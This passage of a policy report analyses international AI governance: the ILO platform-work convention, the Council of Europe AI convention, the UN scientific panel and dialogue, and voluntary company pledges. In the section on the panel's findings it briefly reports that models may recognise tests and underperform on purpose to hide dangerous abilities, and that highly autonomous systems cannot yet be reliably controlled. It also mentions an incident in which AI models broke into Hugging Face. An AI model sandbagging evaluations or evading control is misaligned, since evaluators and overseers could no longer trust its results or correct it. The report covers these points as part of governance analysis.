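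Article 2 lets a government exclude "limited categories" of platforms or workers from all or part of the convention if including them would raise "special problems of a substantial nature". The government must first consult employers' and workers' organisations, then report the exclusions and its reasons to the ILO. Privacy International wanted this option removed. A government could use it for a real difficulty, such as a small cooperative that can't afford a review procedure. But the convention doesn't define "limited", and a government under pressure from a large delivery company might interpret the word broadly.

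Article 24 requires states to protect platforms' commercially sensitive information. *New ILO convention recognizes AI as a tool for labor management* (2026), by the Latin American digital rights group Derechos Digitales, raises the concern that companies will use this to keep their algorithms secret, since the article does not require states to weigh secrecy against workers' rights. De Stefano replies that the clause can't cancel the rights to information and explanation elsewhere in the treaty, and that Mexico's government made this point during the talks. Courts would probably agree that a platform can't refuse every explanation. Deciding how much detail it may leave out is harder, and the convention, unlike EU data protection law, has no procedure for doing so.

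The convention takes effect twelve months after two states have registered their ratifications, and at first it binds only those two. It binds each later member a year after that member registers its own ratification. Because the vote was in June 2026, the convention cannot enter into force before June 2027, so no driver can rely on it now. It needs only two ratifications, compared with 38 for Convention 108+, so its entry into force will be little indication of how many workers have gained anything.

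As BIICL explains, every ILO member state must submit a new convention to its competent national authority, usually parliament, within twelve months. This duty also applies to the United States and New Zealand, though no state has to ratify the convention.

### The employers' case

Employers' representatives objected that "regulating technology" was outside the ILO's mandate. Derechos Digitales reports that they also expected rules on algorithms to hold back innovation, intrude on companies' operations and expose their intellectual property. It says the United States and some other governments supported the employers. The US delegate, Lorenzo Riboni, told the Conference that his government did not support a prescriptive, binding convention for parts of the economy that change quickly.

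Derechos Digitales responds to the point about the mandate by comparing software with a human manager. When a person assigns tasks, rates performance and punishes mistakes, that is considered management, and labour law applies. It is hard to see why the ILO should lose its authority when software does the same things to the same workers. The convention's articles support this argument, since they deal with what platforms tell workers and how they treat them, and do not prescribe how to build a system.

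The worry about secrecy is stronger, because a fraud detection system works less well once fraudsters know what it looks for. A platform therefore has a legitimate reason not to publish its rules. That reason counts against a public register with full technical detail, but much less against telling one driver which of his trips looked suspicious.

Riboni's objection also has some force, because ILO conventions are hard to change. ITUC had itself proposed a faster procedure for amending parts of the text as technology develops, but the final provisions omit it, and a substantial change would need a new convention. The negotiators dealt with the problem by keeping the wording general, which should help the text last but leaves drivers unsure what they can demand.

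### How the ILO supervises a ratified convention

A state that ratifies the convention must report regularly on its law and practice under article 22 of the ILO constitution. For most conventions, reports are due every six years after the first. Unions and employers can send their own comments. A committee of independent legal experts reviews the reports and comments and publishes its criticisms. Each June, a committee of the Conference publicly questions about two dozen governments on the most serious cases.

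A union or employers' organisation can also file a "representation" that a state is not observing a convention it has ratified. Another state that has ratified the same convention, or a delegate to the Conference, can file a more serious complaint, which may lead to a commission of inquiry. The driver can't use either procedure himself, but his union can file a representation if, say, the government lets platforms ignore requests for review. The case would be against the government, so it would not reopen his account.

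The ILO can't fine anyone. If a state ignores a commission of inquiry, the Conference can recommend action by other members, as it did in 2000 over forced labour in Myanmar, but it rarely does. Most of the pressure comes from publicity and repeated questioning. Few governments will worry much about that pressure over how app drivers are treated, but the UN resolutions on automated decisions offer even less, and unions have a standing right to start the ILO process.

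### Could the text serve other workplaces?

Employers also use software to manage many people who have never worked for a platform. Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights* cites a 2025 OECD survey of 6,047 managers in six countries. In the United States, 90% of managers worked in firms that used at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79% in the European countries surveyed. The tools' uses included setting schedules and monitoring working time. Nearly two thirds of the managers who used them had at least one concern about the tools' trustworthiness.

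The article argues that workers need an explanation and a review because a system they can't inspect has affected their livelihood, and that this can happen as easily in a warehouse as on an app. Convention No. 193 would not bind employers outside platform work, but legislators could copy its approach, and national courts sometimes use ILO texts to interpret domestic law even when the texts don't bind the parties. The article concedes that workplaces differ and that some already have adequate ways to appeal.

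The convention's precedent is the Domestic Workers Convention of 2011, which also covered one neglected group of workers. The ILO later addressed some of the same problems for workers generally, in a 2015 recommendation on moving informal work into the formal economy and a 2019 convention on violence and harassment. This history shows that a narrow convention needn't prevent broader ones. It is weaker evidence that the 2011 convention caused the later texts, because campaigns against harassment at work were growing anyway.

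Copying the wording would also give many workers less protection than they might expect. Suppose a supermarket's scheduling software cuts a cashier's hours from 30 to 18 a week. If Article 15 applied to her, she could ask why, but she would have no clear right to a review, because she still has her job and the shop has paid her for every hour she worked. A broader convention would need to cover reduced hours and restore the requirement for human review.

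The ILO could negotiate a convention covering supermarkets and warehouses, which are plainly within its mandate, although the platform convention took three years from the decision to put it on the agenda. Borrowers and benefit claimants have no comparable organisation that gives them seats and a complaints procedure, so negotiations on a treaty for them would have to start elsewhere.

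## The Council of Europe's convention on AI

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the closest thing to a general treaty for borrowers and benefit claimants. It aims to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and unlike the ILO's platform convention, it is not limited to one sector. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. Its ministers adopted the convention on 17 May 2024 and opened it for signature in Vilnius that September, but it is not yet in force.

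The Council of Europe (2024) published the convention as No. 225 in its treaty series. Few of its 36 articles specify exactly what an official or a company must do. This is normal for a framework convention, in which the parties decide how to carry out general duties at home and keep meeting to consider more specific rules. The preamble allows for "further instruments" on particular issues. An earlier Council of Europe draft was slightly more definite, mentioning both binding and non-binding instruments for specific sectors.

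Eleven states outside the Council of Europe, including Canada, Japan, Mexico and the United States, joined the negotiations. The EU also took part, and 68 representatives of civil society and industry attended as observers. These details come from the explanatory report issued with the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024). The report is a useful guide to what the drafters meant, but not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty.

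### The duties in the text

Articles 7 to 13 set out seven principles: human dignity and autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability, and safe innovation. For most of them, each state must "adopt or maintain" measures, so a state whose existing laws are sufficient need not pass new ones. Under the explanatory report, states can also comply through guidance, administrative measures and support for industry self-regulation.

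Articles 14 and 15 concern people affected by AI systems. If a system could significantly affect human rights, the state must ensure that relevant information about it is recorded and available to authorised bodies and, "where appropriate", to the people affected. They must get enough information to contest a decision "made or substantially informed by" the system, and be able to complain to a competent authority. Article 15 guarantees procedural safeguards, but only in accordance with the international and national law that already applies. Where the context calls for it, states must also try to ensure that people know they are dealing with a machine.

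Article 16 requires measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout a system's life. These include, "where appropriate", testing before first use and after significant changes.

The same article requires each state to assess whether it needs a moratorium, ban or other measure for uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The text doesn't name any such use. If a government concluded in good faith that a system for scoring citizens on their social behaviour was compatible, it would have met this duty, although the system might still breach other articles.

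Each state must have an independent domestic body to oversee compliance. The state must also report to a Conference of the Parties, made up of the parties' representatives, within two years of joining and periodically after that. The Conference can make recommendations on how to interpret and apply the treaty, hold public hearings, help settle disputes and consider additions to the text. It can't fine a state or hear an individual's complaint. The convention lets the Conference decide how reporting will work, and it sets up no equivalent of the ILO's independent experts, who review governments' reports.

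### Private companies, security and defence

The treaty applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf, such as a contractor that runs a benefits system. For all other companies, each state can either apply the convention's principles and obligations or take "other appropriate measures" to address the risks. It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and can change it at any time. During the negotiations, the United States pressed for a treaty limited to the public sector, and the European Commission resisted.

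*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database on Overheid.nl, showed three declarations in late October 2026. Norway will apply the obligations to private companies. The EU will do the same through its AI Act for companies that sell, supply or use AI systems in the EU. Ukraine chose other appropriate measures but did not specify them.

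The explanatory report states that a party need not legislate for private companies and may use voluntary measures, so a code of conduct for banks could be enough in Ukraine, though the country might still pass a strict law. The drafters expected such states' approaches "to develop over time" but set no deadline.

The EU's declaration is firmer but adds little to what companies must already do there. European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the European Parliament voted 455 to 101 in favour, with 74 abstentions, and describes the treaty as a global baseline and the AI Act as a higher standard. Once the treaty is in force, the EU will also be obliged to other parties to meet that baseline, so it could not repeal the act without replacing it.

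States need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, though they must still respect international human rights law. The convention does not cover national defence, which is outside the Council of Europe's mandate. It does cover ordinary police work, such as using face recognition to find a burglar, but a government can exempt an intelligence service's use of the same software to look for spies. The convention has no procedure for an outsider to check whether a government is claiming the national security exemption honestly.

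Federal countries can also reserve the right to take on only the obligations that their constitutional division of power allows, provided that the convention still applies to the central government. This would let the United States ratify without binding the police forces or benefits agencies of individual states. The treaty permits no other reservations, but countries have less need of them because they can choose how to treat private companies.

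### Who has accepted it

Two parties have ratified the convention. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, as the Council of Europe (2026) announced, and Bosnia and Herzegovina did so on 28 October, according to the Council of Europe treaty office's list for that month. The office's list for November adds no others. The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. Of the two parties, only Bosnia and Herzegovina is a member state, so the treaty needs three more ratifications, including at least two from member states.

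The convention is not yet in force, although some web pages state that it is. The Council of Europe's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* may add to the confusion by calling it the "world's first internationally binding legal text" on AI. The convention is designed to be binding, but it will not bind anyone until it enters into force. Even if the last three ratifications arrived before the end of December, the waiting period would delay entry into force until 1 April 2027.

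The Council of Europe (2026) reported that Albania's signature on 15 June brought the number of signatories to 21. They are the EU, fifteen Council of Europe member states (including Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine) and five non-members (Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay). No EU country has signed separately. Argentina, Australia and Mexico helped negotiate the text but have not signed.

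The preamble calls for a "globally applicable" framework, but most countries, including Brazil, China, India and Kenya, can't sign the convention because they took no part in the negotiations. They can join only by invitation after it enters into force, and every existing party must consent to the invitation.

### What an affected person would gain

Suppose an agency stops a woman's disability benefit after an AI system flags her file as suspicious. The agency is a public authority, so if her country had joined the convention, it would have to apply the convention to the agency. The convention's explanatory report lists welfare benefits and creditworthiness among the areas where harm from AI could become a human rights violation. If her government accepts that the system has a significant effect on human rights, she should receive enough information to contest the decision.

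She would keep that protection even if an official signed the decision, as long as the system "substantially informed" it. This is a clear improvement on laws limited to solely automated decisions. However, the explanatory report leaves each state to define the phrase, so one government might apply it to a risk score that officials usually follow, and another only to a score that they always follow.

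The treaty does not mention human review. Its explanatory report gives human review before or after the decision as an example of a safeguard, and adds that the reviewer should have the necessary competence, training and authority. A lawyer could cite that passage, but a government could reply that the report is not part of the treaty.

The convention's definition of AI leaves another gap. It covers systems that infer from their input how to produce an output, and the explanatory report contrasts these with simpler software that carries out rules written only by people. Australia's Robodebt scheme relied on simple arithmetic, so the convention probably wouldn't cover it, despite the harm it did.

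The refused loan applicant has a weaker position than the benefit claimant because her lender is private. In Norway the convention's articles would apply to the lender. In Ukraine she would have whatever protection the government chose to provide. In the EU she would depend mainly on data protection law and on the AI Act's postponed rules on credit scoring. The convention also requires remedies only for violations of human rights, so a simple mix-up of names might not qualify, as under the UN covenant.

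She may get indirect help from the European Court of Human Rights. In *Demir and Baykara v. Turkey* (2008), the Court held that it could take other treaties into account when interpreting the European Convention on Human Rights, even treaties that the state had not ratified. A judge deciding whether an opaque scoring system violates the right to private life could therefore look to the AI convention for a common European standard. It is uncertain how much weight the AI convention would carry, especially while so few states have ratified it.

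### What it would require of a frontier developer

The convention would require very little of the California developer. It has no special category for the most capable models, no common test, no standard for protecting model weights and no level of danger at which a developer must delay a release. Its risk assessments could cover a model that helps criminals shut down a hospital, since that threatens the right to life, but each government would decide what to ask of the company.

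The treaty does not cover research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This exclusion probably covers most training. It is less clear whether it covers a model that a company's own staff use every day, because the text does not specify to whom a system must be available. The exception for harmful testing might cover an incident like the OpenAI models' break-in at Hugging Face, at least if the models had reached people's private data. According to the explanatory report, the design and development of a system that later goes on sale should also comply with the treaty.

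One duty does extend to unreleased models. Article 25 requires governments to exchange relevant information about AI's significant effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, including risks that arise in research and in the private sector. The research exclusion expressly preserves this duty, so a government that learned of a dangerous result in a laboratory would have some obligation to tell the others. But the duty applies only "as appropriate", and the article gives governments no new power to obtain the information from a company.

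US ratification might not change much. The US government could declare that it would use other appropriate measures for private companies, then cite President Trump's voluntary agreement with technology executives. Other parties could criticise that choice at the Conference but would have trouble proving a breach.

### Too general to bind?

Before the convention's text was final, the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, objected that the provisions were so general and declaratory that states would apply them differently. The Supervisor's representatives had taken part in the process as members of the EU delegation. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE), by contrast, warmly welcomed the finished draft. It had asked for a treaty addressed to all stakeholders, with mechanisms to ensure that states carried it out.

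A defender of the convention can answer that framework treaties usually start out vague and gain force through later texts. The 1985 ozone convention set no limit on any chemical. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main ozone-depleting gases, and further agreements then phased them out almost completely. Other framework treaties have gained less force over time.

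| Subject | Framework treaty | First specific protocol | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone layer | 1985 | 1987, limits on chemicals | Near-complete phase-out, with every UN member taking part |
| Climate | 1992 | 1997, emission limits for industrialised countries | The United States never ratified the protocol, and world emissions kept rising |
| National minorities (Council of Europe) | 1995 | None | Independent experts developed the standards through published opinions on each country |
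| Biomedicine (Council of Europe) | 1997 | 1998, ban on human cloning | Later protocols on transplants, research and genetic testing, but Britain and Germany never joined |
| Tobacco | 2003 | 2012, illicit trade | The protocol entered into force in 2018 |

As the science advanced, parties to the Montreal Protocol could also tighten limits on chemicals already on the list by a two-thirds vote, and the new limits bound even the states that had voted against them. An amendment to the AI convention, by contrast, takes effect only after every party has accepted it, so a single government could block one indefinitely. A separate protocol would avoid this veto, because it would bind only the states that ratified it.

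The first additions to the convention are non-binding. In November 2024 the committee that drafted it adopted HUDERIA, a method for assessing an AI system's effects on human rights. HUDERIA gives officials some of the detail that Article 16 lacks. A recommendation on AI and education followed in September 2026. The Conference of the Parties can't add anything until the convention is in force.

The ozone and biomedicine examples show that a vague treaty need not stay weak. The complaint about private companies still holds, because a state can join this convention and indefinitely avoid imposing firm duties on them. For people subject to automated decisions, a protocol that guaranteed human review and covered private lenders would be a realistic next step, since many European states already accept both ideas. A protocol on frontier models would achieve far less without the United States and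 China, and most of the states likely to ratify it have no frontier developers to regulate.

Negotiators finished the human cloning ban within a year of the announcement of Dolly, the first sheep cloned from an adult animal. Hardly any government wanted to allow human cloning, and no industry depended on it. By contrast, banks already rely on automated scoring, and governments want the economic and military benefits of frontier AI.

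## The United Nations dialogue and scientific panel

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess AI and a yearly dialogue on how to govern it. Nearly every country belongs to the UN, including Brazil, China, India and Kenya, which can't yet join the Council of Europe's AI convention. Neither the panel nor the dialogue can make binding rules, but their supporters hope that shared evidence and regular talks will bring governments closer to agreeing on some.

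### What the UN can decide

Most UN bodies can only make recommendations, but the Security Council can bind every member state when it finds a threat to international peace. In 2004 it ordered all states to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups. In theory it could do the same for the weights of a dangerous AI model, but the United States or China could veto such a resolution.

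| Body | What it can do about AI | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| General Assembly | Adopt resolutions and open treaty negotiations | Its resolutions on AI do not bind states |
| Security Council | Impose binding duties on all states | Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States each have a veto |
| UNESCO | Adopt recommendations and ask members to report on them | It can't penalise a member that does nothing |
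| Scientific panel | Assess research and publish its findings | It may not prescribe policy |
| Global dialogue | Let governments and others compare approaches | It does not negotiate binding rules |

UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, produced the most detailed of these texts. Its members adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. The recommendation says that people should know when AI has informed a decision about them. If the decision affects their rights, they should be able to learn the reasons and put their case to a staff member who can correct the decision. The text also rejects using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance.

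On paper, UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence would help the refused loan applicant more than Brazil's law does, because it calls for a human reviewer and covers decisions that AI merely informed. But she can't enforce it. It also offers little on frontier AI. UNESCO's members adopted it a year before ChatGPT appeared, and it sets no test for a model that can break into computer networks. The United States was not a UNESCO member at the time. It rejoined in 2023 and has announced that it will leave again at the end of December 2026.

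The General Assembly adopted two resolutions on civilian AI in 2024, both without a vote. The United States led the March resolution, which urged states not to use AI systems that they can't operate in line with human rights law. China led the July resolution, which dealt with helping developing countries build their own AI capacity. That September, world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology that included a commitment to create the panel and the dialogue.

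### The panel and the dialogue

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities*, better known as resolution 79/325, set up both the dialogue and the scientific panel. The Assembly adopted it without a vote on 26 August 2025, eleven months after the Compact.

Panel members serve for three years in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and the United States and China have two each. The panel publishes one main report a year and can add shorter briefs. It reviews existing research and has no right to inspect a laboratory or demand a company's data, so it depends on what developers and outside researchers publish.

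The dialogue lasts up to two days a year and alternates between Geneva and New York. Companies, researchers and campaigners take part alongside governments. The co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, write a summary afterwards.

The co-chairs of the second dialogue, on 3 and 4 May 2027, must hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. Those understandings will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact at the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. The Assembly may also use that review to decide whether the panel and the dialogue should continue.

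Both bodies must exclude military AI, and states discuss autonomous weapons elsewhere. This exclusion is hard to apply to cyber risk, because a hospital's security team and an army can use the same model to look for software flaws.

### The first meeting in Geneva

The first dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. EJIL:Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars, puts attendance at more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives a similar figure. But CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that the co-chairs counted more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. Even the lower country count is nearly three times the number of countries that took part in negotiating the Council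 of Europe's convention.

Two days left little time for 163 delegations to bargain. The programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gave the panel an hour on the first morning to present its report, followed by two hours for governments. Three minutes for each delegation would have taken more than eight hours. Other sessions dealt with AI's social and economic effects and the gaps between countries' capacities.

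The outcome document is the summary by the co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a page by the UN's technology office, lists the four areas in which they saw "emerging convergence":

- AI holds promise if countries weigh its risks and build the capacity to use it.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills shape which countries can develop and govern AI.
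- Human rights, and children's safety in particular, matter throughout a system's life.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Hardly any government would object to these points, none of which sets a test for frontier models or gives anyone a right to contest a decision.

### What the panel found

The panel published its first findings a few days before the meeting, in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). On frontier systems, it found that companies largely design the safety tests for their own models and set their own thresholds for holding a model back. Governments mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. The panel concluded that without independent assessment, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill".

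The tests are also becoming less reliable. Some models may recognise a test and could score badly on purpose to hide a dangerous ability. The panel found no reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems. Its co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said in an interview in Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) that there is currently no scientific guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

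The panel also documented how few countries build these systems. In 2025, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models, those in China 35, and those in the rest of the world 13. The United States and China together produced about 88% of the total. Private companies produced 91% of all the models.

The panel illustrated cyber risk with Claude Mythos Preview and other models from the spring. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in Firefox in 2025, but 423 in April 2026 with advanced models helping to find them. An attacker with the same tools could have found the flaws first. AISI's November results for GPT-6.2 Astra have already overtaken these examples, so governments that rely on a yearly report will often be working from old evidence. The panel's shorter briefs could help with this.

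On human rights, the panel found that many systems that make decisions about people are not transparent enough, which makes it harder to hold anyone accountable or obtain a remedy. It also found that human oversight is not yet a measurable requirement. There is no agreement on when an overseer must step in, whether they must be able to reverse a decision, or who is responsible for mistakes.

The panel says that putting a reviewer at the end of a process, or at every step, "does not automatically improve outcomes". It would assign people mainly to cases that are uncertain or need context or ethical judgement. This view fits the experiments on automation bias but doesn't independently confirm them, because the panel does no experiments. The panel also identified more than 40 types of AI governance instrument and found little evidence about how well they work.

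The report represents a broad consensus, and no member has to endorse every point. Members from the United States, China and Russia took part, but they serve in a personal capacity, so their governments have not accepted any of it.

### What governments want

During the General Assembly's high-level week in September 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). The leaders disagree about what the UN should do.

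The EU, Australia and Uruguay want AI that respects international human rights law, and EJIL:Talk! found explicit references to that law in their statements at Geneva. The best argument for this position is that the law already exists. Most states have joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, so negotiators could start from duties those states have accepted. Human rights also protect people from their own governments, which may use AI to watch them or wrongly cut off their benefits. Human rights law is less useful for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. The right to life gives a government reason to prevent attacks on hospitals, but it doesn't specify which result on a hacking test should delay a model's release.

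The Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries, put access and capacity first. Its statement did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. The statements from Türkiye, Japan and a group of states promoting AI capacity-building did not mention human rights either. The legal scholars conclude that a rights-based approach divides countries.

However, the omission is weak evidence that these governments oppose rights. Uruguay belongs to the Group of 77, and Japan has signed the Council of Europe's convention. A statement on behalf of more than 130 countries tends to include only what all of them will accept. Civil society groups from developing countries want both development and rights. In the *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum*, the Forum and the Global South Alliance asked the dialogue for development based on rights.

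The panel's report supports the case for capacity. It cites a UN count of 118 countries, most of them in the global South, that take no part in the main discussions on AI governance. AI models also give unsafe answers more often in languages with little training data. In Tigrinya, which millions of people speak in Eritrea and Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". A health ministry can't protect patients from such errors if it has no way to test the system, whatever legal rights those patients have.

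Some of these governments also worry that safety rules will keep them out. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, took calls to slow frontier AI seriously but told the Security Council that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, was more dismissive of the risks, saying, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia."

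The legal scholars think access is the subject most likely to produce real commitments. They are probably right, because a rich country can pay for computing power or training without accepting any limit on its own companies. For the same reason, an agreement on access alone would do little to reduce frontier risk.

The United States opposes UN-led regulation. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's membership with 117 votes in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against it. An American diplomat called the selection "nontransparent" and, according to the Philippine newspaper Inquirer, told the Assembly, "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies". The diplomat was concerned that authoritarian governments might influence those bodies. Guterres said he had chosen the 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates after an independent review by three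 UN bodies.

The United States has a stronger case against UN regulation of AI than against the panel, which has no regulatory authority and so takes none from governments that accept it. Governments that use AI for surveillance have the same vote in the General Assembly as those that don't, and a UN process that takes years could lock in rules for a technology that changes in months. Most frontier developers are also American, so the United States can regulate them directly. But American law can't control a model trained in China, and it gives other countries no say over the models they depend on.

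China backs the Group of 77's position, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. The best argument for it is that an organisation with permanent staff and a budget could train officials and share computing power all year, whereas the UN dialogue meets for two days a year. Chinese companies also publish many of the best open-weight models. The panel noted that such models let countries keep sensitive data at home and that the producer can't revoke access.

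China would probably have a good deal of influence over an organisation it hosted, and wider access would not by itself require anyone to test a frontier model. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the United States and China as moving further apart, which raises the chance that states will choose between competing forums.

Other governments want binding rules or closer oversight. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Türkiye called in September for a UN convention on AI, which suggests that a government can leave human rights out of a statement without opposing international law. Finland and Norway launched an appeal for testing before release, independent evaluation, common standards and possibly a new international institution. The Norwegian government says 22 leaders supported it at the launch. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe,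 Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026) reports 21 countries, with neither the United States nor China among them.

### The call from Barbados

On 23 November 2026, Barbados and the UN held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. More than 250 delegates attended, according to 谭's *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (2026). allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that Guterres made his call for a framework within a year at the summit, warning that AI was driving "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind".

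He suggested that countries start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). He accepted that no single approach would suit every country, but wanted comparable evaluations, shared terms and lessons from serious incidents. If testers in London and Nairobi used the same method on the same AI model, for instance, each could rely on the other's result.

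The summit also issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. Xinhua reports that the call urged governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the global South. Participants proposed shared regional pools of the chips that run AI, so that every country would have a basic level of computing power. They also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, according to Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley. Shared chips could serve both aims, since a country needs computing power to test models as well as to use them.

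The next day Guterres told the Security Council that agreeing on common baselines and evaluation methods was not enough, and that companies must also be accountable. Xinhua reports that he compared AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, which people trust because governments hold the makers to account. The comparison supports firm national regulators as much as the UN, because national authorities license most aircraft, medicines and reactors, often under shared international standards.

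### From a finding to a rule

Supporters of the dialogue argue that talk itself helps build norms. The moderator of an event on inclusive AI policy, which the Global Network Initiative wrote up, said that meetings like the dialogue can give direction while regulation follows. The best precedent is climate change, where governments created a scientific panel in 1988 that published its first assessment in August 1990. The General Assembly opened treaty negotiations that December, and governments finished the text by May 1992.

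That treaty set no binding limits on emissions, though, and the United States took part in the talks. Governments also approve the climate panel's summaries line by line, which is slow but makes the findings harder for them to disown later. The AI panel can publish without government approval, which makes it more independent but its findings easier for governments to disown.

The panel found that companies largely design their own safety tests, but this finding would have to pass through several steps before it obliged a developer to accept an outside test.

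| Step | Earliest date | How it could stall |
|---|---|---|
| The panel describes in detail what a sound outside test requires | Before May 2027 | The topics it has named for briefs do not include frontier testing |
| Governments accept outside testing as a "common understanding" | Around the May 2027 dialogue | They settle for wording too vague to apply |
| The review of the Compact takes up the idea | From September 2027 | Capacity and funding crowd it out, or the Assembly ends the process |
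| The Assembly endorses a baseline or opens treaty talks | Late 2027 | The United States or China rejects the result |
| Countries with frontier developers legislate | No date | Their governments decline to act |

Several of these problems could arise before May. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, and his successor may not press as hard for the framework. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the change as coming at a critical moment for AI governance. Funding is also a weak point. The UN must support the panel and the dialogue from existing resources, and the resolution invites voluntary contributions, including from companies. Donors must disclose their contributions, but a panel that took money from AI developers would still find it harder to convince people that it is independent.

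The consultations may be the biggest obstacle. The resolution requires the co-chairs to seek agreement but doesn't specify how many governments must agree. UN consultations of this kind usually aim for consensus, which would let the United States weaken or block a text it disliked. The co-chairs could instead report what most governments support, but a majority view would put less pressure on the states that rejected it.

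Guterres's deadline of November 2027 is realistic only for a voluntary framework. Governments took eleven months just to agree on how the panel and the dialogue would work. The ILO took three years to produce its platform convention, even with a long-established procedure and a permanent staff.

The talks have had one concrete result, a scientific panel that governments promised in 2024 and that published a report in 2026. There is less evidence that the talks have changed how any company tests its models. It would be better evidence of a norm if governments began to cite it when justifying their decisions, for example if the US government explained why an American model could go on sale without a test that most other countries expected.

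An understanding on automated decisions should be easier to reach in May, because governments could repeat the UNESCO wording on reasons and human review that most of them accepted in 2021. It would then be harder for a government to deny that the loan applicant is owed an answer, although her lender could still ignore her until her country passed a law. On frontier AI, governments could agree that someone other than the developer should test the most capable models, but without the United States and China, that understanding would cover very few of the companies that train them.

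## Voluntary commitments by companies and groups of states

Companies and small groups of governments have made their own commitments without waiting for the UN. Since 2023, every leading American AI developer has signed at least one public pledge about testing or controlling its models. These pledges are not legally binding, so a court won't enforce one merely because a company signed it. A pledge can still change what a company does if outsiders can detect violations and penalize the company for them.

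### How a pledge gains force

Outsiders can check whether a company has kept a pledge only if the pledge is public, and a deadline makes this easier. The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024 agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. xAI had published only a draft by then. It gave itself three more months, missed that deadline too, and released the final version in August. Nobody could fine xAI for the delay, but outsiders could see it because the deadlines were public.

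After an executive order of 2 June 2026, the US government drew up a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier systems but did not release it. In the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of policy advocates urged President Trump to publish it. While such a framework stays secret, a company that ignores it risks trouble with officials but not with customers or the press.

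Companies are easier to compare when they all answer the same questions. The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, issued a code of conduct for AI developers in 2023 through its Hiroshima process. Since February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has collected and published companies' answers to a standard questionnaire about the code. Twenty organisations took part in the first round. Nobody audits the answers, but readers can see that one company describes how it protects its model weights while another answers only in general terms.

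Customers can also make a pledge enforceable by writing it into a contract. If a hospital buys access to a model on condition that the developer follows its published safety framework, the developer breaches the contract if it skips a promised test. The contract does not help another hospital that has no agreement with the developer and is attacked by someone using the model.

Courts and regulators can act when a company's public promise turns out to be false. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has treated broken privacy promises as deception since the 1990s, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion after the FTC accused it of violating an earlier order about such promises. In 2002 California's highest court let an activist, Marc Kasky, sue Nike for false advertising over its public statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories. Nike settled, and California voters later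 limited such suits to people who had lost money or property. These cases depended on claims specific enough to be false, and a promise to test models "where appropriate" is rarely that specific.

Legislators may also borrow a pledge's wording. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention base their definitions of an AI system on the one in a non-binding OECD text.

### The main texts compared

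| Text | Date | Signers | Main promises | Deadline | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
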